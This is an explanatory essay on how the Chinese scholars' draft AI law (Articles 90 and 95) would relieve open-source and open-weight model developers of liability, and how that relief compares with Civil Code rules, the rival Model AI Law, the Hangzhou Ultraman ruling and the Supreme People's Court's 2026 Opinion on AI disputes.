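# Open-source liability relief in the Chinese scholars' draft AI law

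## What is the scholars' draft, and who would pay for AI harm under it?

The scholars' draft is an unofficial proposal for a national Chinese law on artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 96 articles on state support for the industry, the rights of users, the duties of companies, and liability when AI causes harm. Two articles are unusually lenient towards open-source AI, meaning AI that anyone may use, change and share. Article 90 exempts open-source foundation models (large general models on which others build their own products) from shared liability for what others do with them. Article 95 exempts "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. The effect of either clause depends on the ordinary liability rules around it.

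### Authors and standing

Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, led the group that wrote the draft, which had seven members from seven institutions. Five of the others teach at Chinese universities, most of them specialist law schools. The remaining member, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The group presented the text in Beijing on 16 March 2024, and an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law posted it on WeChat the same day. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology produced the English translation that most foreign readers use.

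The text has no legal force. Professors cannot introduce bills in China, and the draft is not a ministry position even though Cheng worked on it. Scholars' drafts are still a normal step in Chinese lawmaking. Global Times reported at the launch that academics usually offer two or three versions before an important law passes. This draft competes with a Model AI Law that a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has published since 2023, and with a Zhejiang University version that appeared in October 2026.

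Zhang (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), argued for a fairly loose law in the style of "general principles", with development as its goal and the details to follow in stages. That helps to explain why the draft has so many blanks, including the size at which extra duties apply to a foundation model and the date the law would take effect.

### Progress towards an official law

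China still had no national AI statute on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had put an AI law in its legislative plan in 2023.

Official language has become more urgent during 2026, though unevenly. The five-year plan for 2026–2030, released in March, calls for better AI laws and ethics guidelines, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) by the safety organisation Concordia AI, which does not mention any call for speed. In the same month, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI (Global Times, 2026). Concordia AI concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent and that lawmakers would more likely keep adding AI provisions to existing statutes.

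The 2026 agenda of the State Council, China's cabinet, includes faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for the AI Law. At the same briefing Jiang praised the very large open-source models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot and put worldwide downloads of Chinese models above 10 billion, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, repeated the promise on 3 November and spoke of "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Neither is reported to have given a date for a bill.

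Meanwhile, the legislature is addressing liability one sector at a time. In August 2026 it took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its autonomous-driving function is on, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). Legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defended this approach in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They favor sector rules first and a general law once conditions allow, because the risks differ so much between industries. But they also named the allocation of legal liability as one of the critical gaps to fill now.

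### Why open models make liability hard

Software is open source when its author publishes the code under a licence that lets others use, change and share it. To make an AI model, developers run code over a large body of training data to produce weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. If they put the weights online for download, the model is open-weight, even if they keep the training code and data private. People often call these models "open source" too. Article 94 of the scholars' draft defines five terms but does not define "open source".

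A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the logs, block a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these controls over that copy. The new holder can run it offline, train it further, remove its safeguards against dangerous requests, and pass the result on to people the developer doesn't know.

Several parties may share responsibility when an open model causes harm. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest of AI law from the law firm Merits & Tree, the Chinese company ModelBest's small open models, called MiniCPM, have been downloaded more than 38 million times, and Samsung plans to put them into several of its flagship phones. If an assistant built on such a model gave advice that injured someone, the cause might lie in the original training, the phone maker's changes, or what the user typed,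 and the injured person could see almost none of this.

If the law made the original developer pay whenever its model caused harm, the developer would in effect be insuring strangers it cannot supervise, and a small team would be foolish to publish anything. Never making the developer pay would also cause problems. The developer knows the most about how the model was made, and only the developer can deal with a dangerous ability before release. Whoever removed the safeguards may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

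### The law that applies already

Chinese courts can hear such a case without an AI statute. Under the default rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, a person who wrongly or carelessly harms another's rights has to pay for the damage. The same article allows other laws to presume fault, so that the defendant has to disprove it, and Article 1166 allows them to impose liability without fault. No statute has done either for AI in general, so the injured person normally has to prove fault, which is difficult when the evidence is inside someone else's model.

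Product liability is the main way around this. Under Articles 1202 and 1203 of the Code, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The injured person may claim from either the producer or the seller, but still has to show a defect. A free model also may not count as a product, since China's Product Quality Law defines products as things processed or made for sale.

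The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, supplement the Code. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) noted that they build on existing laws. They apply to anyone who offers text, images or other generated content to the public in mainland China. Article 9 gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content, so a company cannot treat its chatbot's output as somebody else's speech. The measures also have a filing system. In July 2026 regulators announced that seven AI services running on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed their filings, according to Merits & Tree.

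Article 2 of the measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public as a service. On that wording, a laboratory that runs a public chatbot is plainly a provider, but one that only posts weights for download can reasonably argue that it is not. The measures are mainly a tool for regulators, and an injured person still has to claim compensation under the Civil Code.

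### What the draft would change

Zhang and colleagues kept the principle that a party pays when it is at fault. They tied fault to a list of statutory duties and shifted the burden of proof for the riskiest systems.

Under the first paragraph of Article 85, the provider of an AI product or service pays if the product or service caused damage and the provider failed in its duties under the law. Those duties include assessing security risks before launch (Article 42) and providing safe and stable functions (Article 46). If a company's medical advice app told a man having a heart attack to go to bed, he would have to point to a breach of such a duty to be compensated.

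The second paragraph is stricter and covers critical AI, which Article 50 defines to include AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters and scale of use. The provider of critical AI pays unless it proves that it was not at fault. A medical app would very probably qualify, so the company would have to disclose its records and show that it had been careful. The patient would still need to prove the damage and its connection to the app. The draft sets no cap on compensation, but a cap in another law would apply unless the developer or provider acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

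Article 85 covers providers, meaning those who supply AI products and services. Article 86 covers users and developers. A user who is at fault pays for the harm, and a developer or provider that failed in its own duties bears "corresponding" liability, which in Chinese tort law usually means a share proportional to its part in the damage. The draft reserves a heavier rule, joint and several liability, for a few situations. Under that rule, the injured person may collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, who then divide the cost among themselves. A rich company may therefore have to pay the full amount if the other wrongdoer has no money.

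Article 87 covers one of those situations by adapting the notice system that the Civil Code already uses for online platforms. Suppose a user of an image service makes fake nude pictures of a woman. She can send the provider a notice with her real identity and some initial evidence. The provider must promptly pass the notice on to the user and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If it fails to take adequate measures in time, it becomes jointly liable for the additional harm. If she suffered damage of 100,000 yuan before the provider should have acted and another 40,000 yuan afterwards, the provider shares liability for the 40,000. If the provider knew or should have known what the user was doing and took no action, it is jointly liable with the user without that limit.

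All of these measures require a running service. The developer of a downloadable model cannot close a user's account or block prompts on someone else's computer, so a notice would achieve little even if the developer wanted to help.

Article 88 connects the draft to product liability. A person injured by a defective AI product may claim from the producer and the seller, and a provider or user who has already paid can recover the money from them. Where the provider is also the producer and seller, the victim may claim under either the draft law or the ordinary product rules. The product rules require the victim to prove a defect but not fault, while the draft's critical-AI rule makes the provider liable unless it proves it was not at fault.

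Article 89 adds punitive damages against a party that knew of significant safety risks and did not take the necessary measures, if the circumstances are serious. Article 1207 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages for defective products only after death or serious injury to health. The draft does not require either, and it covers services as well as products, but it gives no formula for the amount. Under Article 91, if the provider or user is insured, the victim could claim directly from the insurer, and the wrongdoer would pay any shortfall.

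Fines are separate because they go to the state. For an ordinary violation under Article 82, the regulator first orders a correction, issues a warning and confiscates illegal income. A company that refuses to make the correction faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the maximum rises to 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. These two figures are equal at a turnover of 1 billion yuan. For a company ten times that size, 5% would be 500 million yuan, but the drafters did not specify that the higher figure applies. The managers responsible could personally face fines of up to 1 million yuan and a temporary ban on holding senior posts.

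Under Article 93, regulators may reduce or waive a business's fines if it has a working compliance system, cooperates with the investigation and corrects its mistakes. Developers and providers that admit guilt may get lighter criminal penalties on similar terms. The article covers only administrative and criminal penalties, so the company behind the medical app might avoid its fine and still owe the patient full compensation.

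## What does the draft exempt open-source AI from, and why?

Besides the exemptions in Articles 90 and 95, the scholars' draft has one other article devoted to open source, Article 19.

### The three clauses

In Article 19, Zhang and colleagues would have the state support open-source platforms, communities and projects, and encourage companies to publish source code, hardware designs and application services. The article also encourages people in open-source projects to agree on licensing, intellectual property and how to divide responsibility. Under Article 465 of the Civil Code, however, a contract normally binds only the parties to it, so a third party injured by a product may sue the laboratory that trained the model even if the licence puts all responsibility on the company using it. The licence would only help the laboratory recover any damages from that company afterwards.

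Under Article 90, whoever develops, provides or uses a derived AI is liable for the harm it causes. The provider of the underlying foundation model is jointly and severally liable with them only if it knew or should have known of their illegal activity and failed to take the necessary measures, and damage followed. The drafters added that "this does not apply" if the foundation model is open-source.

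Judging by Zhang Linghan's own account, the exception lifts only the joint liability. Grammatically, "this" could refer to the whole paragraph, which would also free the company that built the derived product. But Zhang wrote that the party building on a foundation model bears the liability, and expressly included open-source foundation models. The account appeared two months after the draft in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a set of short essays by several of the drafters and others.

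Article 95, the exclusion clause, lists personal or family use, scientific research, and "free and open-source AI". In English, "free" could mean free of charge or free to use as one likes. But two of the drafters, Zhang Linghan and Han Xuzhi, used the phrase 免费开源 in their essays, and 免费 only means free of charge. The natural reading is that the AI must be both free of charge and open-source.

### A worked example

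Suppose a laboratory trains an image model and posts the weights online for free. A company uses the model to build an image service and charges customers 30 yuan a month. One customer uses it to fake photographs of rats in a restaurant kitchen, and the restaurant's owner loses 200,000 yuan in sales. Months earlier, a researcher had written to the laboratory to warn that the company ran the service without filters and that customers were using it to smear businesses, but the laboratory did nothing.

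The customer is at fault and has to pay. The company could also be liable, because it charges for its service and so cannot use the exclusion clause. It had to assess the risks before launch and restrict customers it found breaking the law. Article 41 also requires it to check the open-source frameworks it relies on for vulnerabilities. The Hangzhou Internet Court reasoned similarly in a case about a platform whose users made pictures of the character Ultraman. It held the platform liable partly because the platform had adapted an open-source model for a specific use and earned money from the results, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*.

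The laboratory's position depends on how it supplied the model. The table assumes that a model with downloadable weights counts as open-source.

| How the laboratory supplies the model | Does the draft apply to the laboratory? | Is the laboratory jointly liable under the draft? | What else could the owner rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, through its own servers | Yes | Yes, because it knew and did nothing | The laboratory's breaches of its own duties |
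| Open weights, free of charge | No, under Article 95 | No | The Civil Code |
| Open weights, with paid support | Yes, if the payment means the model is not "free" | No, under the Article 90 exception | The laboratory's breaches of its own duties |

With the closed model, the laboratory could have cut the company off. The owner may collect all 200,000 yuan from it.

With the free open model, the owner has to rely on the Civil Code. Article 1169 makes anyone who helps another person commit a tort (a civil wrong) jointly liable. But the laboratory published the weights before it knew anything about the company, and it could not take them back. The owner's claim would be much stronger if the laboratory had kept helping after the warning, for example by fixing a fault in the company's copy.

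The result is strangest when the company pays the laboratory for support, say 300,000 yuan a year to keep the model running well. The laboratory knows its customer and could withdraw its engineers, yet the exception still protects it from joint liability. It would owe only a share for its own failings, such as skipping a risk assessment. If a court put that share at 20%, the laboratory would pay 40,000 yuan. The owner's lawyer would probably reply that paid support is itself an AI service, and that Article 87 makes service providers jointly liable when they ignore abuse they know about.

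### What counts as free, and as open-source?

Much of this depends on two terms that the drafters left undefined. One is "free", which is hard to apply because many laboratories give away a model's weights but charge for access to the same model on their own servers. Li Zixuan, a director at the Chinese developer Zhipu, said in an interview that a company can become famous by releasing a model openly and still earn money from paid access (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu's open releases are outside the draft law if "free" describes the download, but hardly any commercial laboratory qualifies for the exemption if it describes everything the company does with the model.

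In an essay in the 2024 collection, Han Xuzhi argued that law can regulate only human conduct, not technology itself, and described the exclusion as covering the act of providing AI free and open-source. On that reading, the law would not apply to the free download but would apply to paid access to the same model. This is the most sensible reading, and it explains why the image company in the example is not exempt. But it fits the wording of Article 95 poorly, because the article lists "free and open-source AI", which is a thing, alongside two activities.

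"Open-source" raises a different problem because the term comes from software. A programmer can read source code to see what a program does, but cannot read a model's weights in that way. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei (2026), in *从代码开源到权重开放* ("From open code to open weights"), treat the two as different kinds of openness. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also analyse openness component by component. According to the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (2025), critics said that Meta's Llama 2 was not fully open because Meta restricted access to the training data and limited commercial use.

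The scholars' draft has no such breakdown, so a model is either open-source or not. A test that required developers to release the training data would exclude most of the Chinese models that officials praise as open-source. A Chinese court would therefore probably accept downloadable weights under a permissive licence as open-source, though the draft doesn't settle the question.

The overlap between the two exemptions adds to the uncertainty. If every open-source model were free, Article 95 would already exclude them all from the law, and the exception in Article 90 would never matter. Lawyers usually try to read each clause as having some effect, which here means reading Article 90 as protecting open models that are not free, such as one that a laboratory licenses for a fee or sells with support. But Han discussed the Article 90 exception as part of the case for excluding free open-source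 provision and did not mention paid open models, so the drafters may have made the same point twice.

An open model that the law still covers is also subject to the second paragraph of Article 90, which requires the foundation-model developer to sign an agreement or standard contract with the developer, provider or user of the derived AI. The agreement or contract must cover the scope of authorisation, usage restrictions, risk handling and legal liability, and the paragraph has no open-source exception. Individual contracts are not feasible for a popular model. Developers have published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang.

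A standard licence that people accept when they download the weights might be enough. But common licences such as MIT contain no usage restrictions, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not accept licences that forbid particular fields of use. A laboratory that wrote real restrictions into its licence could therefore no longer qualify as open-source under that definition. It might avoid this problem by stating in the contract that there are no restrictions.

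### What exclusion removes

Article 95 has no size limit. Under Articles 50 to 57, the developer of a foundation model large enough to count as critical AI would normally have to set up a security unit with a named head, assess the model at least once a year, fix any problems it found, warn users about risks and have an emergency plan. Providers would have to register within seven working days after the regulator told them that their AI was critical.

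Article 77 adds duties for general AI, which the draft defines broadly enough to include today's large chatbot models. Developers would have to make these models safe through value alignment (training them to act in line with human values) and other means, test them regularly, and report the results to the regulator.

None of these duties apply if the model counts as free and open-source. The Chinese company Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3 online in July 2026, after the model had ranked first on a front-end coding leaderboard. If its licence met the two conditions, the draft would require nothing of Moonshot for that release. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, keeps duties on open models that pose a systemic risk.

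Some of the duties that the exemption removes would achieve little anyway. An emergency plan that ends with switching off the model is useless once thousands of people have copies. A safety assessment could still help, because the developer can carry it out before release, while it still has full control. Cheung and Wang describe a stricter proposal by the Chinese scholar Huang Li, who would prohibit the release of weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. They also quote a Zhipu engineer who thinks publication changes little, since most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. That argument is reasonable for mass misuse, but a single attacker may need only a few good answers from a model.

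Han's reading might leave some of the duties in place. If the law excludes only the act of providing AI, a laboratory that trains a model for public release is still developing AI, and the rules for developers could apply to it. Han did not draw that conclusion, and warned that extra duties on providers of free open-source AI would damage the open-source community.

Exclusion would also disadvantage the laboratory. Article 24 of the draft would let developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided that the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer must also clearly mark the source. A laboratory outside the law could not rely on this rule and would have to fall back on the Copyright Law, whose list of permitted uses does not mention AI training. Read literally,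 Article 95 would even cancel much of the support for open source in Article 19, though the drafters probably meant it to lift only the duties.

Exclusion does not give anyone immunity either. Han wrote that the Civil Code governs personal and family use, which is also on the Article 95 list, and the same logic applies to free open-source AI. The restaurant owner could still sue the laboratory for ordinary negligence, but would lose several advantages that the draft gives victims. The laboratory would not have to disprove fault even if its model were critical AI, and the owner could not claim the draft's wider punitive damages. Prosecutors and consumer organisations could not use Article 92 to sue on behalf of large groups of victims.

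On a strict reading, the draft could also leave a provider that charges for its open model better protected against joint liability than one that gives its model away. The draft covers the paid model, so its provider can invoke the Article 90 exception and argue that this special rule overrides the Civil Code's joint liability for helping a wrongdoer. The provider of a free model cannot invoke the exception because the draft does not apply to that model.

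### The drafters' reasons

The drafters' main argument is that the provider of an open model has little control over what others do with it. Han wrote this in the 2024 collection, along with the point that open source is an important part of the AI industry. The argument about control is convincing for the period after release but much less so for careless training or testing beforehand. A rule based on control would keep the duties a laboratory can perform before it posts the weights and drop the others.

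Cheng Ying, the drafter from the government-linked institute CAICT, looked at liability along the supply chain and argued that current rules tend to place it on the company that offers the service, although that company often has little technical control over the model. Cheng's remedies included a clearer division of responsibility between foundation models and those who build on them, a notice-and-removal rule for services, and an exemption for open-source models. The exemption does not help the service companies Cheng was worried about. If the laboratory that made the model cannot be held liable, the service company is the defendant most likely to have money.

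Zhang Linghan saw the exemption as part of a wider industrial policy. Zhang called China a "leading chaser" in AI and wanted the law to leave companies some room for mistakes. Zhang's essay repeats a line from People's Daily's coverage of Premier Li Qiang's talks with German business leaders, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang proposed exempting research and free open-source AI and concentrating the heavy duties on critical AI. These proposals conflict when a free open model is large enough to be critical, and in that case the draft applies the exemption.

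The exemption would also extend existing Chinese practice. Researchers at Tongji University Law School found that China's rules already include an open-source exemption for releasing a model on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). Article 95 would put such an exemption into a national statute and apply it to every duty in the law.

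### Is this charitable immunity again?

The American legal scholar Bryan Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that liability should not depend on openness at all, and that special treatment for open source revives the discredited theory of charitable immunity. American courts used that theory from the nineteenth century to protect charities, especially hospitals, from claims by people they had injured. One justification was that donors had given their money for good works, not to pay damages. Most states had abandoned the doctrine by the later twentieth century, because a careless hospital harms its patient just as badly when the treatment is free. Choi thinks donating code is no better a reason for immunity.

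Choi's objection, which was not written about the Chinese draft, applies differently to the draft's two exemptions. The best defence of Article 90 is that it rests on lack of control, not generosity. It relieves the laboratory of liability for other people's wrongs, but the injured person can still sue the company and the user. A laboratory covered by the law also remains liable for its own breaches of duty.

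Article 95 is harder to defend on the ground that laboratories cannot control the models they release, because it applies only if the AI is free. A laboratory cannot recall a downloaded model whether it sold the model or gave it away. The condition looks like a reward for giving, and Li's remarks about Zhipu show that giving models away can be good business. Still, Article 95 leaves the laboratory under the ordinary fault rule, so it is not an immunity like the one charities had. Choi's argument is stronger against the relief from safety duties than against the draft's treatment of compensation.

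Another reply is that society gains enough from open models to justify special protection. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, called for a liability shield, arguing that open-source AI is "indispensable" to American leadership in technology. That may be a reason to subsidise open models, but a shield makes the people they injure pay for the subsidy. Chinese scholars are also divided on this. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) ("Updating the law on AI product liability") concluded that product liability law needs no separate defence for open source.

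### Later views and revisions

Zhang Linghan has since taken a more qualified position. Cheung and Wang name Zhang among the experts who favour tiered regulation of open-weight models, with stricter control at the higher tiers, citing a 2025 article by Zhang and He Jiaxin on legal safeguards for "responsible innovation" in open-source AI. Zhang had already hinted at this in the 2024 essay, writing that foundation-model providers should bear an "appropriate" duty of care. Article 61 of the draft would grade AI by its importance and the harm it might do, but Article 95 excludes free open models, so applying tiered rules to them would require narrowing that exclusion.

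It is less clear whether the group has revised the draft. In April 2025, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported an "updated academic proposal" but did not identify it in the opening summary. The date suggests it was the competing Model AI Law, whose version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) ("A new approach to AI for good"). The subject matter fits both drafts, because the scholars' draft also has rules on training data, safe harbours and medical AI.

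MLex described clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and a stronger safe harbour for companies that run generative AI services. The fair-use change would help with the copyright problem that Article 95 creates for free open models. Neither change concerns who is liable when someone misuses an open model, and there is no reported amendment to Article 90 or Article 95.

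## Have Chinese courts and lawmakers adopted the idea?

Guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026 lets Chinese courts give open-source developers some relief, on narrower terms than the scholars' draft proposed. The relief depends partly on how openly developers explain their software's risks. National lawmakers have not passed an AI law, so Articles 90 and 95 of the scholars' draft remain proposals. The Model AI Law is a competing proposal based on permits.

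### The rival Model AI Law

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates into English the first version of the draft, which came out of a research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Article 2 covers the research, development, provision and use of AI in China, without distinguishing between open and closed systems. The government would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit, while developers of anything else would only have to file it with the authorities. Huang Li's proposal, by contrast, would ban the release of the most dangerous weights outright.

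Permits would still be awkward for open-source work. Article 24 requires a developer to get the permit before research begins, and Article 25 restricts permits to legal entities established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, so a loose group of volunteers could not qualify. If a safety problem dates back to the development stage, Article 34 requires the developer to suspend the product or take it down until the problem is solved. An open-weight developer could not fully comply because it cannot suspend or take down copies that have already been downloaded.

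*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) appeared on 16 April, a month after the scholars' draft, and kept the negative list. It also proposed AI open-source communities and related guidelines for companies, the economist Liu Gang said in Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept the list too. It included incentives for open source and a "safe harbor" for liability from generative AI, aimed particularly at cases where the cause of the harm is uncertain or many parties share responsibility.

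A company in a safe harbour is still subject to the law and is protected only while it meets certain conditions, such as acting promptly on complaints. Article 95 sets no such conditions, so a laboratory could skip safety testing and keep its protection. Conditional relief gives developers a reason to be careful, but compliance costs money and developers are less certain of the outcome. The updated proposal that MLex reported in April 2025 offered its safe harbour to providers of generative AI services, which would do little for a laboratory that posts weights but runs no service.

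### The Ultraman case

The Hangzhou Internet Court's Ultraman ruling, reported in February 2025, shows how a court dealt with an open model before there was any special guidance. The plaintiff held exclusive licensing rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The defendant ran a platform that offered LoRA models for making images. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of further training that takes little computing power. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that steers the model towards a particular style or character. Users made pictures substantially similar to the protected ones.

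According to Just Security, the court found the platform liable for contributory infringement, meaning it had helped others to infringe. The platform had not taken adequate preventive measures, which breached the Interim Measures and China's separate rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered media).

The platform owed a higher duty of care because it served end users directly and had modified the open-source model for specific uses. A company that adapts a general model for a narrow purpose can foresee its output much better than the laboratory that released the model for general use. The platform also profited directly from the images, so the court expected it to understand what its service produced.

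This is consistent with the general rule in Article 90 but fits less well with its open-source exception. The exception applies whether or not the laboratory makes money from its model, while the Hangzhou court treated profit as a reason to expect more care. But the defendant was the platform, so the court did not decide what the original developer of an open model owes people harmed by it.

### The Supreme People's Court Opinion

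The Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) ("Opinion on hearing AI-related disputes in accordance with the law") is the first set of rules on AI cases from China's highest court. The court published its 24 articles on 7 September 2026, and they took effect the same day. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explained in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinion is a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law but carries significant authority in practice.

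Under Article 2 of the Opinion, courts dividing liability should consider how open and closed large models differ in their technical principles, in how their risks spread, and in how far anyone can control them. Article 3 makes fault the default basis of liability. When judging fault, courts consider the system's autonomy and transparency, the precautions the developer took, and what was technically possible. A laboratory that cannot recall a downloaded model therefore has a reasonable argument against liability even without a special open-source rule.

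A separate article covers open-source software, and the lawyer You Yunting (2026) quoted it in full in *最高院出台新规* ("The top court issues new rules"). The article on open-source software begins with a rule that courts should weigh the type of licence, its restrictions, the safety and compliance measures, and the extent of disclosure, and then give open-source developers and providers "appropriate" relief from liability.

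The article then adds a rule for code modules with a more definite result. It applies to developers and providers who offer some of the code modules needed to develop AI software for free and as open source, and who publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. If someone else uses a module and infringes another person's rights, the court may find the developer or provider not liable.

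Court officials published a commentary on the same day. According to An Ranran's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), they reasoned that people who give software away should owe a lower duty of care because they earn nothing from licensing it and usually cannot control how others use it. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, gave much the same reasons in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

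Han Xuzhi made the argument about control in support of the scholars' draft. The argument about money is weaker because free releases can be good business, as they are for Zhipu.

### Are model weights "code modules"?

For companies like DeepSeek, much depends on whether model weights count as code modules, and the wording suggests they do not. Nobody writes weights as code, and it is a stretch to call a complete model "some of the code modules" needed to develop AI software. A training script or a data-processing library fits that description much better. The court also used the term "large models" in Article 2, but not here.

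Still, several early commentators assumed the article matters for models. An Ranran listed foundation models, along with software frameworks and training tools, among the things developers release as open source. You Yunting tested the article against the licences of four well-known models. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* ("Using the courts to fasten AI's seat belt"), considered the Opinion not clear enough about the limits of the exemption for open and closed models.

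A model release usually contains software as well as weights, so courts will probably apply the weighing rule to whole models and keep the code-module rule for smaller parts. A laboratory that releases a complete model could then expect some relief from liability but could not count on a full exemption.

### Does the relief reach beyond intellectual property?

The open-source article is in the Opinion's section on intellectual property (Articles 12 to 16). *以人为本智能向善* (Liu Xinyuan, 2026), a piece in the court system's newspaper, and *规则转译* ("Translating the rules"; Sun Haoliang, 2026) both discuss it under that heading. On this view, the open-source article could help the developer of an open model in a copyright case like Ultraman, but not in the restaurant case, where fake photographs damage a business's reputation.

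The wording is broader than the heading. It refers to "cases involving open-source software" and to 侵权责任, the Civil Code's general term for tort liability, which covers physical injury and damage to reputation as well as copyright. The rule on AI-generated content in the same part, by contrast, mentions copyright expressly. There are reasonable arguments for both a broad and a narrow reading, but the placement is hard to explain if the court meant the rule to cover every kind of harm.

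A judge who takes the narrow view can still be lenient through Articles 2 and 3, but not under the ordinary product-liability rules, which do not require fault. Sun Haoliang explained that physical AI products such as self-driving cars fall under those rules, while generative AI mostly produces information and is in principle subject to the fault rule. By contrast, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* argued in 2024 that AI need not be tangible to be a product, which could expose some open models to liability without fault.

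### What "may" leaves to judges

Under the open-source article, judges should (应当) weigh the listed factors, and they may (可以) release a developer who meets the conditions of the code-module rule, but they do not have to. The article doesn't specify when they should refuse.

A company's knowledge of the abuse would be an obvious reason to hold it liable. Jiang Peishan's *技术不是“免责牌”* ("Technology is no exemption card", 2026) reports that the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, considered what should happen when AI companies ignore obvious infringement. The committee thought companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility, and it did not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code. That article makes an online service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights and failed to act.

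Posting weights for download may not count as running an online service, but a judge could use the same reasoning when deciding whether to grant the exemption. The laboratory in the restaurant example ignored a specific warning. Article 90 would still spare it joint liability, whereas a judge following the Opinion could count the ignored warning against it.

This flexibility is useful because a judge can treat a student who shares a script differently from Alibaba, but it also creates uncertainty. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, argued that blanket strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt the big companies. Those small developers are also the least able to pay for a lawsuit to find out how a court would interpret "may".

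An Ranran reported that an AI developer who denies infringement in a copyright case also has to produce its training-data sources, its training records and an account of how the model operates. This requirement could be the most uncomfortable part of the Opinion for a laboratory that publishes its weights but keeps its data secret.

### Would today's licences be enough?

You Yunting looked up the licences of four Chinese models on Hugging Face and found that all of them disclaimed liability but none described the model's functions or risks. DeepSeek-R1 uses the standard MIT licence, which has two paragraphs, the second of which is the disclaimer. The licence for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has three clauses and the one for Kimi K3 has five, with the disclaimer last in both. Qwen3.8-27B uses the longer Apache 2.0 licence, which has three clauses on liability. One of them makes anyone who charges for the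 software responsible for their own promises to customers.

A disclaimer such as "We accept no responsibility" attempts to shift the loss, while a disclosure such as "this model invents facts and can produce convincing fake photographs of real people" helps the next developer prevent it. You Yunting, a lawyer, recommended that licences state the model's intended uses, known limitations, safety risks and prohibited uses, and give people a way to report problems. The lawyer suspected that companies keep their licences short so that customers' legal departments will approve them quickly, and expected the Opinion to force companies to update them.

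The Opinion requires a public explanation but does not say that it must be in the licence, which makes the finding less damaging. Developers often describe a model's abilities and weaknesses in a separate technical report or on the download page. A court could accept such a description if it covers safety risks and not only benchmark scores.

The advice on prohibited uses is harder to follow, because a licence that bans military or medical use might look responsible to a judge, but the Open Source Initiative would not accept it as open-source. The Opinion directs courts to consider a licence's restrictions but does not specify whether more restrictions help or hurt the developer.

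### Comparison with the academic drafts

The table compares the Opinion with the two exemptions that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

| | Scholars' draft | Supreme People's Court Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Guides courts in applying existing law |
| What gets relief | Open-source foundation models (Article 90); free and open-source AI (Article 95) | Open-source software, with a special rule for free code modules |
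| Must the developer disclose risks? | No | Courts weigh disclosure, and the code-module rule requires it |
| Effect on compensation | No joint liability under Article 90; Article 95 leaves the Civil Code in place | "Appropriate" relief, or no liability if the judge agrees |
| Effect on safety duties | Article 95 removes all those in the draft | None |

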